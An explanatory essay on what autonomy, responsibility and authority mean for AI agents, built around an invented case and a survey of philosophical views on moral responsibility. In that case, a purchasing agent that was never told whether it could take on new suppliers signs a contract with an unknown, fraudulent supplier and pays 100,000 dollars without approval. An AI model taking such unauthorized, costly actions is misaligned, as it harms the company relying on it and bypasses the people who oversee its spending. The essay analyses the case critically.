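# Operational Autonomy, Responsibility and Authority in AI Agents

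## What it means for an AI agent to act on its own, to be responsible and to have authority

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that plans and takes actions through software tools over many steps to reach a goal. Organisations use agents to write code, process documents and answer customers, and some agents can buy things. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after returning an answer, an agent can alter records, send messages and move money, and it can run for hours unsupervised. Some people conclude from this independence that the system itself is responsible for what it does, and some conclude that people ought to trust its judgment, even over their own. Both conclusions depend on words ("autonomous", "responsible", "authority") that have several meanings.

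The term "agent" has no agreed definition. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) found only one formal governance framework for agents, published by Singapore's government in January 2026. The framework's drafters acknowledged the lack of an agreed definition and listed common features instead, chiefly some independent planning and action over several steps toward a goal set by a user. Raji and Bashir also reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers and found that agents were classified either by their pursuit of goals or, under the heading of moral agency, as the agent of a particular principal (the person or body on whose behalf someone acts). That heading covers two ideas. An estate agent acts for a principal, whereas a moral agent, as philosophers use the term, is a being that has duties and that others can rightly praise or blame for how it meets them. Something could act for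 a principal without being a moral agent.

### How an agent works

An AI agent works in a loop. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) give the steps as plan, act, observe and repeat, and they do not count a system without this loop as an agent. Software around the model first gathers the instruction, any relevant documents and a record of what has happened so far. The model takes this text as input and outputs a next step, such as a request to search a supplier directory. The software runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The model then outputs another step, and the cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is finished, the agent reaches a limit or a person stops it.

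Reid and colleagues use "harness" for the software that runs this loop and "scaffold" for the extra software that gives the model particular tools or a memory. The harness can contain approval checkpoints, where the loop stops until a person agrees. An agent's independence therefore depends partly on the harness's settings, since the same model can run with a checkpoint at every step or with none.

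When Reid and colleagues write that an agent "plans", they mean that it produces outputs we would associate with planning if they came from a human. They do not imply understanding, intent or moral agency. "Notices" and "chooses" have the same limited meaning in the case that follows.

### A purchase that goes wrong

In an invented case, a company's purchasing manager gives an agent a standing instruction to keep parts in stock and costs down. The agent can read price lists, search the web, exchange emails, sign contracts and pay from a company account. One night the usual supplier raises its price. The agent looks for alternatives, finds a supplier that nobody at the company has ever dealt with, signs a contract and pays. The supplier is fraudulent, and by morning the company has lost 100,000 dollars. Nobody had told the agent whether it could take on new suppliers.

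Several parties contributed to that payment. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe a supply chain in which a developer creates and trains the model, a deployer adapts it to a specific use, and a user uses it for actual tasks. In the example, the developer is an AI laboratory. The deployer is a software firm that built a purchasing product on the laboratory's model and connected it to email and banking. The user is the company, acting through its purchasing manager. Reed and colleagues add a recipient, someone affected by the result who had no part in producing it, such as the old supplier who lost the order.

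(The labels shift in European law. The EU's AI Act calls the developer a "provider", and its "deployer" is the party that Reed and colleagues call the user.)

Each party in this chain knows different things. The laboratory may know that a convincing website can easily fool its model, but it does not know that anyone is using the model to buy parts. The company knows what it is buying but may know nothing about the model's weaknesses. The software firm between them customises the model for the setting where the harm occurs, and is often smaller and less technically capable than the laboratory.

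### Initiative, persistence and reach

Three features make the purchasing agent look independent, and they can occur separately.

Initiative is starting steps that nobody asked for. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper that reports no experiments, Ferreira (2026) argues that most current agents have less initiative than how long they run would suggest. They carry out many steps, but only after a request, a schedule or an event triggers them. Ferreira calls this reactive agency. A proactive agent compares what it observes with its standing commitments and decides whether, when and how to act. The purchasing agent in the example was proactive because it had only a broad instruction and decided for itself to apply it by seeking new quotes. If it had been following a fixed rule to seek new quotes whenever a price rose by five per cent, the search would have been reactive,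 even with everyone asleep.

Ferreira's account of initiative also includes holding back. For example, an always-on personal assistant receives a critical warning from work, a burst of messages about a school event and a health alert within minutes. The signals alone don't determine their order of priority, which would change completely if the messages were about a child on the way to hospital. The assistant's options include asking, waiting and staying silent. The purchasing agent had these options too, and could have left a note for the manager to read in the morning.

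Persistence is pursuing a goal over time and past obstacles. The user sets the goal, and the agent works out the means and changes them as new information comes in. Reed and colleagues treat this as a defining feature of agentic AI. If one alternative supplier has no stock, the agent tries another. Persistence also lets mistakes grow. Reid and colleagues point out that language models lose track of tasks over long contexts, and that in long-range planning an early error compounds through every later step.

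In November 2026, OpenAI said that its agents complete 46% of delegated research tasks that take humans two to four hours (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). Their success varies by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, which is the running of finished models. Two months earlier, in *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI had announced a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and people at the company still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

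The hours in such figures refer to how long a task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the best-known attempt to measure AI agents this way. METR, which evaluates AI models, has skilled professionals attempt most of its tasks and records how long they take. For each agent, it then fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the human completion time. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. It measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, and METR says explicitly that it does not measure how long an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

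A model's performance can also be uneven on tasks shorter than its horizon. GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks are also more clearly defined than most paid work, with explicit criteria that software can score. It is easier to check whether a program passes its tests than whether an unknown supplier is honest. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

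An agent has reach when it acts across several systems or workflows. The purchasing agent went from a price list to the web, email, a contract and a bank. Some agents also recruit other AI systems as assistants. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much governance the interacting agents share. One organisation may govern them all, several may agree on rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet under no central authority. Their subject is agents dealing with other agents, but control varied in a similar way during the purchase. The company controlled the price list but not the new supplier.

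### Grading autonomy

Operational autonomy is how far a system acts without human direction or approval at each step. (Autonomy in Kant's sense, the capacity to govern oneself by principles one has reflectively endorsed, is a different idea, and philosophers who see a category mistake in the inference mean this difference.) One common way to grade operational autonomy is by what the human does. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adapts a five-level scale of this kind from Feng and colleagues and adds its own scale for agency, which it uses narrowly to mean what a system can perceive and affect.

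| Level | Autonomy: the human's role | Agency: what the system can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: commands each sub-task | Reason and draft from supplied text only |
| 2 | Collaborator: works back and forth with the agent | Use safe local tools, with no outside access |
| 3 | Consultant: confirms direction when the agent pauses | Read external sources without changing them |
| 4 | Approver: signs off before consequential actions | Make outside changes that are cheap to undo |
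| 5 | Observer: monitors and can intervene | Make changes that are costly to undo, including payments |

The two columns vary independently. An agent that scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings to a dashboard has the highest level of autonomy but only a middle level of agency. A system that updates an official record only when an official triggers each step has the lowest autonomy and the highest agency. The purchasing agent is at level 5 on both. Safin and Balta describe almost the same case, an agent that carries out every step of a procurement process while a human watches without approving individual actions, and they rate it the hardest configuration to put into practice. They reason that the more a system runs alone, the fewer chances a person has to catch its errors, so the range of things it can do should shrink. They sketch this trade-off as a set of curves and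 claim no formal relationship, which seems right, since it depends on how reliable the model is at the task.

An agent's level of autonomy on this scale is a design decision. Adding a checkpoint before every payment lowers the agent to level 4 at that step, even though the model is the same. Safin and Balta distinguish such a checkpoint, which applies however confident the agent is, from an escalation, which the agent triggers when it reaches the limits of what it can reliably do. That night, a checkpoint would have held the payment until morning, while an escalation would have stopped it only if the agent itself had assessed the supplier as doubtful.

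Reed and colleagues draw a different distinction, between goal autonomy, the power to choose what to aim at, and solution autonomy, the power to choose how to get there. On their account, only the human user has goal autonomy, and the agent receives solution autonomy. The purchasing manager chose the goal and the agent chose the supplier. The two kinds of autonomy can overlap, because a broad goal leaves intermediate goals for the agent to fill in. Finding a new supplier was a means to cheaper parts, but it was also an objective that no human had set, and the agent pursued it through a dozen smaller steps. Still, the distinction explains how an agent can do surprising things while pursuing a goal that a person gave it.

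Ferreira instead classifies agents by whether anyone holds a mandate over them. A mandate is an authorization that specifies what the agent may do on the holder's behalf, and the holder can revoke it. He calls an agent under a mandate delegated, however freely it moves from step to step, and reserves "autonomous" for agents without one. The purchasing agent is therefore not autonomous by his definition, though it ranks highest on Safin and Balta's scale. Two people could agree about what the agent did and still disagree about whether it "acted autonomously" because they define the term differently.

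In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle object to grading agency at all. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to one another in particular settings, not something a model contains in some amount. They consider talk of "increasingly agentic" systems nonsensical, and also convenient, since it can shift blame from the companies that build a system to the system itself. Their objection applies more to some scales than to others. A scale that records whether a human approves each payment describes an arrangement between people and software, which can be checked directly. Timaite and Castelle grant that such levels are relational to this extent, but they reject the further assumption that a system could come to possess "full autonomy" as a property. The table above does not rely on that assumption.

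### Five meanings of "responsible"

After a loss involving an AI agent, one person at the company might say that the agent was responsible, another that the manager was, and a third that the software firm was. They could all be right, because they could be using "responsible" in different senses.

Sometimes "responsible" only means "being a cause". The agent's payment brought about the loss, much as a storm can be responsible for a damaged roof without being to blame. The manager's instruction, the software firm's link to the bank and the fraudster's offer also contributed, so showing that the agent was a cause does not show that it was the only one.

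Sometimes "responsible" describes a role that exists before anything has gone wrong. The manager, for example, is responsible for procurement. In UK financial regulation, as Reed and colleagues explain, responsibility falls explicitly on the people in a firm who are supposed to foresee risks and devise controls. The company might also say that the agent is "responsible for restocking", meaning that restocking is its assigned job, just as a thermostat is responsible for the temperature.

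Someone is morally responsible for an action if others can properly praise them, blame them or ask them to justify it. They are blameworthy if they deserve blame for that particular action, which usually depends on what they knew and what they could control. Reed and colleagues cite Fraser and Suzor's argument that coherent accountability requires one party to have both knowledge and control. The fraudster plainly had both. The manager controlled the instruction but may not have known how the agent vetted suppliers, if it did. The laboratory had some of the knowledge the manager may have lacked, but no control over how the company used the product.

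Answerability is narrower than blame. A person is answerable for an action when others can properly demand their reasons for it. The manager is answerable for having given the agent access to the company's money, but if she gives good reasons, nobody should blame her. An agent will also produce reasons on request. But Reed and colleagues, relying on work by Barez and colleagues, note that a language model's explanation of its own reasoning need not be true, so producing one is not enough to make it answerable. Ferreira avoids this difficulty by tying answerability to the mandate. While a mandate is in force, an agent's behaviour remains answerable to the principal, and when there is none, responsibility for the agent rests with its owner. Accountability, a related idea, means being subject to a practice in which one must explain, repair or bear sanctions for an outcome. Institutions can set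 up such a practice whether or not they settle who deserves blame.

Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or undergo punishment. It can exist without moral fault, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake, and it can be absent even when people feel that someone ought to pay. Reed and colleagues point out that legal responsibility for a human agent or a machine depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions someone took. Who must pay the 100,000 dollars may therefore depend on a contract between the company and the software firm that neither party wrote with fraud in mind. Whether the agent itself could owe the money is a question about legal personhood.

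### Three meanings of "authority"

Authority can mean authorization, which is permission to act within stated limits, granted by someone entitled to grant it. Ferreira's mandate is a standing form of it. Permission differs from ability. The purchasing agent could pay any supplier because the software firm had connected it to the bank, but it is unclear whether it had permission to pay this one, since the manager never said. Permission also differs from the power to switch the system off. A company can revoke an agent's mandate and a vendor can shut the agent down, and either can happen without the other.

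A source has moral authority when others have good reason to follow its moral judgments. Suppose the agent had reported that the company should drop its old supplier even though the supplier's workers depended on the contract. Anyone who treated that report as settling what the company ought to do would be granting the agent moral authority.

A source has epistemic authority when its say-so gives others good reason to believe something, even in place of their own assessment. For example, a patient who cannot read a scan has good reason to believe the radiologist. If the agent had reported that the new supplier was sound, and the manager had been right to accept this without checking, the agent would have had epistemic authority on that question.

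A person can have one of these kinds of authority without another. A junior clerk may have permission to sign for deliveries but no special knowledge, while a retired fraud investigator may know at a glance that a supplier is bogus but have no right to cancel the order. Deference doesn't prove authority either, since people may defer to a system out of habit rather than for good reason. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people whose job is to review an AI system's suggestions will stop exercising independent judgment and simply approve them.

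### The inference from acting alone

Nobody disputes that the purchasing agent had operational autonomy. The dispute is over what follows from it. Written out with each step showing, the argument for responsibility runs:

1. An AI agent can start a task that nobody asked for, pursue it past obstacles and act across several systems, with no human directing or approving the steps.
2. A system that acts in this way is the author of what it does: the choice of action belongs to the system, and not merely to the people who set its goal.
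3. The author of an action is morally responsible for it, so that others can properly blame the author or demand its reasons.
4. Therefore an AI agent that acts in this way is morally responsible for what it does.

In the example, this conclusion means that the agent is responsible for the payment to the fraudulent supplier. It does not follow that the manager, the software firm or the laboratory is free of responsibility. To show that, the argument would need another premise, that they cannot be responsible for the payment if the agent is.

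The argument for epistemic authority has the same starting point as the first argument but replaces authorship with judgment. Judgment here means weighing evidence, purposes and possible harms well enough to know when a task should be changed, questioned or stopped.

1. An AI agent can carry long and difficult tasks through to success with no human directing or correcting the steps.
2. A system that can do this exercises judgment of its own.
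3. When a source has exercised judgment of its own on a question, its conclusion gives others good reason to believe it, even in place of their own assessment.
4. Therefore people have good reason to believe an AI agent's conclusions on the questions it has worked through, even in place of their own assessment.

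## Whether acting independently makes a system responsible

Medsker and Virmani (July 2026) object to the word "autonomous" at the start of the argument for responsibility. They hold that operational autonomy differs in kind from Kant's self-government by principles, and that people who confuse the two overlook decisions human beings made. The purchasing agent did pay a fraudulent supplier autonomously, but that description leaves out the software firm that connected the agent to a bank account and the company that let it pay without approval.

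The distinction between operational and moral autonomy is older than language-model agents. Tollon, in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines*, takes it from a 2014 chapter by Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman. They defined autonomy in the engineering sense as operating independently of human control and in the moral sense as choosing freely how to act, and they reserved the moral sense for humans. They thought it a category mistake to treat people and artefacts as interchangeable parts of a moral action. A traffic light does the same job as an officer directing traffic, but only the officer could deserve blame. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) makes the same objection to a family of ideas about language models, including the idea that they pursue their own goals.

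Calling the statement "this agent is morally responsible" a category mistake is a strong charge, because it implies that the statement is closer to nonsense than to falsehood and that nothing anyone could build would make it true. Gilbert Ryle, who made the phrase famous in 1949, gave the example of a visitor who tours Oxford's colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is. The visitor has put the university in the wrong class of thing, so seeing more buildings won't answer the question.

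Critics of the inference from operational autonomy to responsibility mostly treat its conclusion as false rather than nonsensical, since they list conditions for responsibility and try to show that present systems fail them. Two properties can also differ in kind and still belong to the same thing. Plenty of people are both tall and honest, though measuring their height wouldn't show that they can be trusted. Similarly, it is fair to call it a category mistake to read a high autonomy rating as proof of self-government in Kant's sense, but this doesn't rule out a machine having both. It is safer to say that a high rating does not entail self-government.

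The argument goes wrong because the word "author" changes meaning between its second and third steps. In a thin sense, the author of an action is whatever selected it from the options. The purchasing agent was the author of the payment in this sense, since it selected the supplier and no person did. In a thicker sense, the action is the author's to defend or regret. Acting alone is enough to make something an author in the thin sense, but only authorship in the thicker sense plausibly brings responsibility.

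A young child can act independently without being morally responsible for the result. A three-year-old with an unlocked phone could order forty boxes of cereal on a stored bank card, without being asked to and despite two error messages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* also uses young children to distinguish causing an outcome from being morally responsible for it. Tollon's own counterexample, a military drone that flies to a programmed location and kills civilians there, is weaker because a human chose the drone's target, whereas the purchasing agent chose the supplier itself.

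An agent can also be responsible while having almost no operational autonomy. A junior clerk whose manager countersigns every payment is still to blame for knowingly submitting a false invoice.

### More independence from the same model

Much of the purchasing agent's independence came from settings. Suppose that in January it runs only when the manager clicks a button marked "find quotes". In February the software firm changes the harness so that every hour it runs the model with the standing instruction and asks whether anything needs doing. The agent now starts work at three in the morning without anyone clicking the button, and most people would say it has acquired initiative. But the model hasn't changed, and it is exactly as likely to trust the same email from a doubtful supplier as it was in January.

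The firm can make the agent more persistent by raising its step limit from 20 to 2,000 and adding a file in which it keeps notes. The agent will then work through the night instead of stopping after ten minutes. These changes alone don't improve its ability to tell an obstacle it should get around from one that should stop it. A supplier's refusal to give a company registration number could be either kind of obstacle.

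An agent's reach consists almost entirely of its permissions. The agent could not make payments until someone at the software firm entered a bank credential, after which it could pay anyone. Tech Policy Press' *The Internet Was Built for Human Agency* identifies the main danger as people granting increasingly consequential permissions to increasingly capable systems, and warns against confusing operational autonomy with moral or legal agency.

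There are two complications. First, memory and access give the model more information, though no greater ability to weigh it. An agent that can read the company register, for example, may reject a new supplier because it was registered only days earlier. Second, some independence does come from the model. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) describes an agent that is asked to buy a cinema ticket. Without further prompting, it checks schedules and reviews, considers what it has learned of the user's tastes, and buys the ticket. Its triggers and permissions do not specify that it should read reviews, and a weaker model with the same settings might have chosen the wrong film.

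Even so, the cinema agent's extra skill is in finding means to an end. Chai and Railton treat agency as a profile of separate capacities, each of which comes in degrees. They list representing the environment, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning and learning, and then autonomy, which they define as exercising the other six without outside control. By that definition, a system can gain autonomy without any change in the other six. Chai and Railton count self-reflection and regulating oneself by norms among the further capacities of more sophisticated agents, outside this list.

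### What philosophers require for responsibility

If acting independently isn't enough to make a system responsible, responsibility must depend on something else. Philosophers disagree about what that is, but a few conditions recur, and present agents meet some of them better than others.

One condition for responsibility is control, which many philosophers have understood as the ability to do otherwise. Tollon objects that Johnson's moral sense of autonomy assumes human choices are free from causal determination, a contested position in the debate over free will. Compatibilists hold that people can be free and responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do, so for them, a machine isn't ruled out just because its behaviour has causes. The ability to do otherwise is a poor criterion in any case. If it only means that the agent would have acted differently had it selected differently,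 the purchasing agent has it. If it means that nothing in the past settled the outcome, a source of physical randomness would give the agent something that some philosophers doubt any human has.

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that responsibility doesn't require the ability to do otherwise. In his example, Jones is considering an action, and Black, who wants him to perform it, stands ready to interfere with his deliberation if he wavers. Jones never wavers, so Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible because he acted on his own. Critics dispute whether Jones had no alternative, but the example shifted attention from the options someone had to the process that produced the action.

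Another condition is knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who flips a switch and causes an explosion they had no reason to expect. That person may well not be to blame. If the purchasing agent could not have found any sign of fraud, an experienced human buyer in its place would have an excuse. If its search results contained warning signs, the answer depends on whether it "knew" what they meant, and that depends on whether a language model has beliefs at all. Whether an agent fails this condition is therefore disputed and varies from case to case.

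In a 1998 book, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza built their account of responsibility on what remained after Frankfurt's argument. They hold that responsibility requires "guidance control", which means that the action must come from a mechanism that is the agent's own and is moderately responsive to reasons. A mechanism is the process that leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation. For it to be moderately responsive, an agent using it must recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, including some moral reasons, and must be capable of acting on at least one sufficient reason to do otherwise. Someone who sees why they should stop but carries on out of weakness can still meet this requirement.

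A tester can check this condition by changing the reasons and watching the behaviour. They could put a fraud warning in the purchasing agent's search results and see whether it still pays, then replace the warning with something irrelevant, such as a new logo. They could also try a moral reason that costs the company money, such as evidence that the supplier uses forced labour. An agent that changed course in the right cases would at least behave as a reasons-responsive mechanism does, but whether it would also be recognising reasons is disputed. Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, applies Fischer and Ravizza's theory to AI and holds that autonomous systems cannot properly satisfy either half of it. She is too quick on responsiveness, because she reads it as engagement with norms among people who hold one another accountable, which requires more than this counterfactual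 pattern of behaviour.

Ownership is a harder test for present agents. *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (2018) explains that ownership requires people to take an attitude towards the processes that produce their behaviour, seeing themselves as the agents of that behaviour. An AI agent readily outputs "I made that payment", but it is hard to say what would be holding the attitude, or for how long. The same model may be running for thousands of other customers at that moment, and the developer can retrain it next month.

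In 1996 Gary Watson distinguished two "faces" of responsibility, attributability and accountability. David Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) argued for answerability as a third. An action is attributable to me if it expresses what I am like. Answerability concerns my reasons for the action, and I am accountable for it if people can hold me to a demand that I ignored. Other philosophers think that answerability is the core of all three. An AI agent may meet the condition for attributability reasonably well. If training has left a model careless about vetting strangers, that carelessness is a stable disposition, and the payment expressed it.

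Present agents fail most clearly at answerability. *Moral and Criminal Responsibility*, a chapter that draws on Watson, points out that to hold people answerable we must consider their capacities when we question them as well as when they acted, and be ready to listen to what they say. Suppose the manager asks the agent the next morning why it paid. The harness starts a new run and gives the model the log of the night's events, and the model composes an explanation from the log. If the software firm had switched to another laboratory's model before she asked, the new model would have explained just as fluently a decision it never made. The manager will probably read either explanation as she would an error report, to find the fault.

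An opinion article in Undark (2026) argues that an AI agent can generate reasons and simulate regret but cannot truly bear a sanction, repair damage or apologise. The claim about repair is too strong, because the purchasing agent could dispute the payment with the bank and might recover the money, which is repair in the ordinary sense. The article is more convincing on sanctions. The agent has no money to lose, so a fine falls on its owner, and if the company switches the agent off, the company loses its services.

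P. F. Strawson proposed in 1962 that holding people responsible consists largely of emotions such as resentment and gratitude, which respond to the quality of other people's will towards us. If someone treads on my hand by accident, it hurts as much as if they did it out of contempt, but I resent only the contempt. Strawson distinguished excusing what someone did from exempting the person. In the Open University's account of his essay, a child is exempt because of who or how the child is. Towards exempt people we take what he called the objective attitude, in which we may manage, treat or train them but do not see them as morally responsible agents.

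Fischer also separates whether someone is an appropriate target of such responses from whether they deserve praise or blame for a particular act. A deceived human buyer is an appropriate target but has an excuse. The purchasing agent seems exempt. The company will adjust, restrict or replace it, and nothing suggests that the payment showed contempt, goodwill or any other attitude toward the company. Someone there may still be furious with the agent, as people sometimes are with printers, but on Strawson's view only appropriate anger would indicate responsibility.

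A few philosophers would resist even this. Moritz Schlick wrote in 1930 that the question of who is responsible is about where a motive would usefully apply, and that punishment has nothing to do with retribution for past wrongs. On this view, blame serves only to improve future behaviour. Developers who train an agent away from a mistake have the same aim, but they alter the thing that would have the motive instead of giving it one, which in a person would be closer to brain surgery than to reproach.

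### Keshet's argument from commitment

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Keshet (2026) tries to settle the disputed cases with a single argument about transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models.

1. Only an agent that can bear commitments can be morally responsible.
2. Bearing commitments takes both intrinsic intentionality and the ability to attribute actions to oneself.
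3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems have neither intrinsic intentionality nor self-attributed action, and so lack free will in that sense.
5. Therefore they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

The third step connects the argument to the literature on free will, but the conclusion follows from the first, second and fourth steps alone. The second step requires two things, so Keshet's argument works if either is missing.

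For the first step, Keshet compares deliberately deceiving someone, which expresses a commitment to a course of action, however bad, with causing harm during an epileptic seizure, which doesn't. Negligence is a difficult case for him because we blame a person who forgets to lock a gate, even though they never committed to leaving it open. He can reply that they were capable of the commitment they failed to keep. With that reply, the step is reasonable.

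Intentionality is the philosophical term for the way a thought is about something. Keshet calls it intrinsic when it holds for the thinker, and derived when it depends on someone else's interpretation. A woman who thinks "there is a dog in the yard" has a thought that means something to her, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer that reads 22°C is about the temperature only because people use it that way, and a wrong reading is a malfunction rather than a mistake. Self-attribution means taking an action as one's own. People who intend to keep a promise can later recognise that they broke it, and can acknowledge the failure or disown the promise.

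Everything then hangs on the fourth step, and Keshet supports it mostly by describing how the models work. At each point a model assigns a score z to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

The sum runs over all the tokens. T is a setting called temperature, and lower values concentrate the probability on the most likely tokens. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, or always takes the most likely one. Keshet argues that the random draw varies the output but doesn't make the system its author, because the system never deliberates among the alternatives or commits itself to one. He thinks writing out intermediate reasoning doesn't change this, because the same mechanism produces the intermediate steps.

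He is right that a random draw is not a choice, but his argument is weakest where he infers from this that the system has no reasons. A simplified version of the purchasing agent's decision has two possible tokens, "pay" at 70% and "ask" at 30%, with the temperature T at 1. Halving the temperature raises "pay" to about 84%, and as T approaches zero it approaches certainty, so someone can remove the randomness by lowering the temperature. Whether the system responds to reasons depends on why "pay" had 70% and whether a fraud warning in the input would have cut it to 2%. If it would, then that consideration made the difference, whichever token was drawn.

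Keshet answers that these shifts reflect statistical patterns, not the recognition of reasons as reasons. That may be so, but describing a mechanism at one level doesn't rule out reasons at another. A neuroscientist could describe the manager's decision as cells firing with certain probabilities, and nobody would infer that the manager had no reasons. Since Keshet accepts that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis, he needs to explain why brain cells can carry reasons and learned weights can't, and sampling doesn't explain the difference. Chai and Railton note that layered networks contain higher-order patterns that can work somewhat like categories and support answers to "what if?" questions, though so far rather shallowly. They leave open how far this can go towards genuine reasoning.

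His account of training is also incomplete. He writes that models learn to predict the next token of human text and that sampling plays no part until they are in use, but this describes only the initial training. Developers then commonly apply reinforcement learning, in which the model generates outputs and training makes those that score well more likely. A present-day agent is therefore more than a record of which words tend to follow which, though reinforcement learning doesn't give it reasons either.

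The symbol grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad set out in 1990, better supports the fourth step. If a system learns every word only through its relations to other words, it is hard to see how any of those words could be about the world for the system itself. Keshet extends the point to models that take in images and sound, citing evidence that they often neglect those inputs in favour of text. Agents complicate the argument because they act and get results back. Chai and Railton describe action as a way of probing the world and correcting one's representations of it. When the purchasing agent tries to pay and the bank declines the payment, the response comes from outside the text, although it reaches the model as more text.

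Keshet replies to three philosophical objections, with mixed success. Daniel Dennett held that if treating a system as having beliefs and desires lets us predict it well, there is no deeper question about whether it has them. Keshet answers that treating a system this way helps us predict its behaviour but doesn't make the beliefs meaningful to the system. But Dennett denied that anything, including a person, has intrinsic intentionality, so this reply assumes what he disputed.

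Functionalists say that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, whether in cells or silicon. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't show that a system's states mean anything to it. Functionalists can agree, because their theory concerns internal organisation, which can differ between systems that behave the same way. Keshet concedes to compatibilists that free will doesn't require exemption from causes, but says that transformers still lack it because statistical correlations govern them. This repeats his inference from how a system samples its outputs to whether it acts for reasons.

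Keshet's argument about commitment is stronger. A model may produce a statement that people ought to keep their promises and, in a later conversation, a justification for breaking them. Keshet says that it cannot reconcile the two or treat either as binding. A current model shown both passages would certainly write something that reconciled them, but that text would not constrain its next conversation unless someone saved it and fed it back in.

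Some evidence complicates the claim about self-attribution. Fenoglio reviews experiments in which models predicted their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, or described tendencies that researchers had trained into them but never named. In the most direct test, Lindsey inserted the internal representation of a known concept into a model's activations and checked whether the model's reports about its own state changed. The model could introspect to a limited degree, but this ability was highly unreliable and depended on context. Keshet's claim that a model's computation involves no self-reference is therefore no longer safe.

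Fenoglio nonetheless reaches a conclusion close to Keshet's. In his view, to have a commitment is to hold a position in a practice where others can challenge you, sanction you and withdraw your entitlements, and no fact about an isolated system can put it in that position. A system could therefore model itself perfectly and still have no commitments. A weakness of this view is that it makes capability irrelevant by definition. It also leaves largely open whether people ought to admit a system to the practice, which is presumably what a defender of machine responsibility wants to know.

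### Reflexive autonomy and delegated agency

Toni Erskine, a scholar of international relations, defines moral agents as those that can deliberate, reflect on their actions and the likely outcomes, evaluate their reasons and act on their conclusions. This test doesn't depend on consciousness or intrinsic meaning. She thinks that states and large companies can pass it through their decision procedures, so a moral agent needn't be human. A machine would need what she calls reflexive autonomy, which means it could evaluate and revise the code and algorithms that guide it, and act for its own reasons. A naval gun that searches for, tracks and fires on targets by itself is autonomous only in a weak, reactive sense. Erskine finds no existing machine that passes the test, and takes no position on whether one ever could.

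The test needs some care with current agents. It can't sensibly require an agent to rewrite its literal code, since humans don't rewrite their neurons. But many agents can edit the standing notes that shape their later runs, and some write software for other agents. Suppose that after the fraud the purchasing agent adds a line to its notes, "never pay a supplier less than a year old". It has revised its own instructions, but it did so to serve the goal of cheap parts without losses, which came from the manager. A reflexive agent would have to be able to ask whether cheap parts are worth the harm to the people who make them, and to act on the answer. Editing notes is a small and ambiguous step in that direction.

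Other writers ask whose agency the agent is exercising, rather than what it lacks. Radanliev (2026), in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, calls this agency delegated. Human beings authorise it for a purpose and limit it, and responsibility stays with those who delegate and design. He compares modern systems with artificial servants in myth, including Talos, the bronze guardian of Greek legend, and the Golem, a clay protector whose maker could deactivate it. He asks what mandate each had, who could override it, and how it failed. The purchasing agent's mandate did not cover new suppliers, and anyone who could have overridden it was asleep. On this view, the 100,000-dollar loss is a management failure in which software was the intermediary. The Undark article reaches a similar position, which it calls "authorized agency", with defined limits on what the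 agent may do and to whom.

This is good practical advice, but as an argument about responsibility it assumes a good deal. Radanliev adopts a deliberately restrictive definition of moral agency, which requires intentional action, normative understanding and accountability, so artefacts are excluded largely by definition. Delegation alone also doesn't keep responsibility with the person who delegates. If the manager had hired a human buyer who took a bribe from the fraudster, the buyer would be to blame, and the manager might not be to blame at all. The delegated-agency view therefore needs an independent reason, drawn from the conditions above, to think that the agent is unlike the buyer.

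Older versions of the view added that designers and users together wholly determine what a system does. Tollon reports that Johnson held this about the computer systems she discussed, but it is hard to maintain about systems that learn. Chai and Railton give the example of AlphaZero, which reached championship strength at chess and Go by playing against itself and found moves that no designer had programmed. The purchasing agent's choice of supplier was new in the sense that nobody intended it. An account of responsibility must separately explain why the people around the agent should answer for something they neither intended nor foresaw. Sven Nyholm has proposed treating person and machine as collaborators, with the person in charge. *Instrumental Robots* replies that supervision isn't enough to make a machine a collaborator, and looks for other grounds for the human's responsibility.

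### The weak conclusion and the strong one

These writers agree on less than their language suggests. The weak conclusion is that operational autonomy is not sufficient for moral responsibility. One counterexample, such as the child with the phone, is enough to establish it. The conclusion doesn't depend on any theory of meaning, consciousness or free will, and someone who thinks that machines will eventually be moral agents can accept it.

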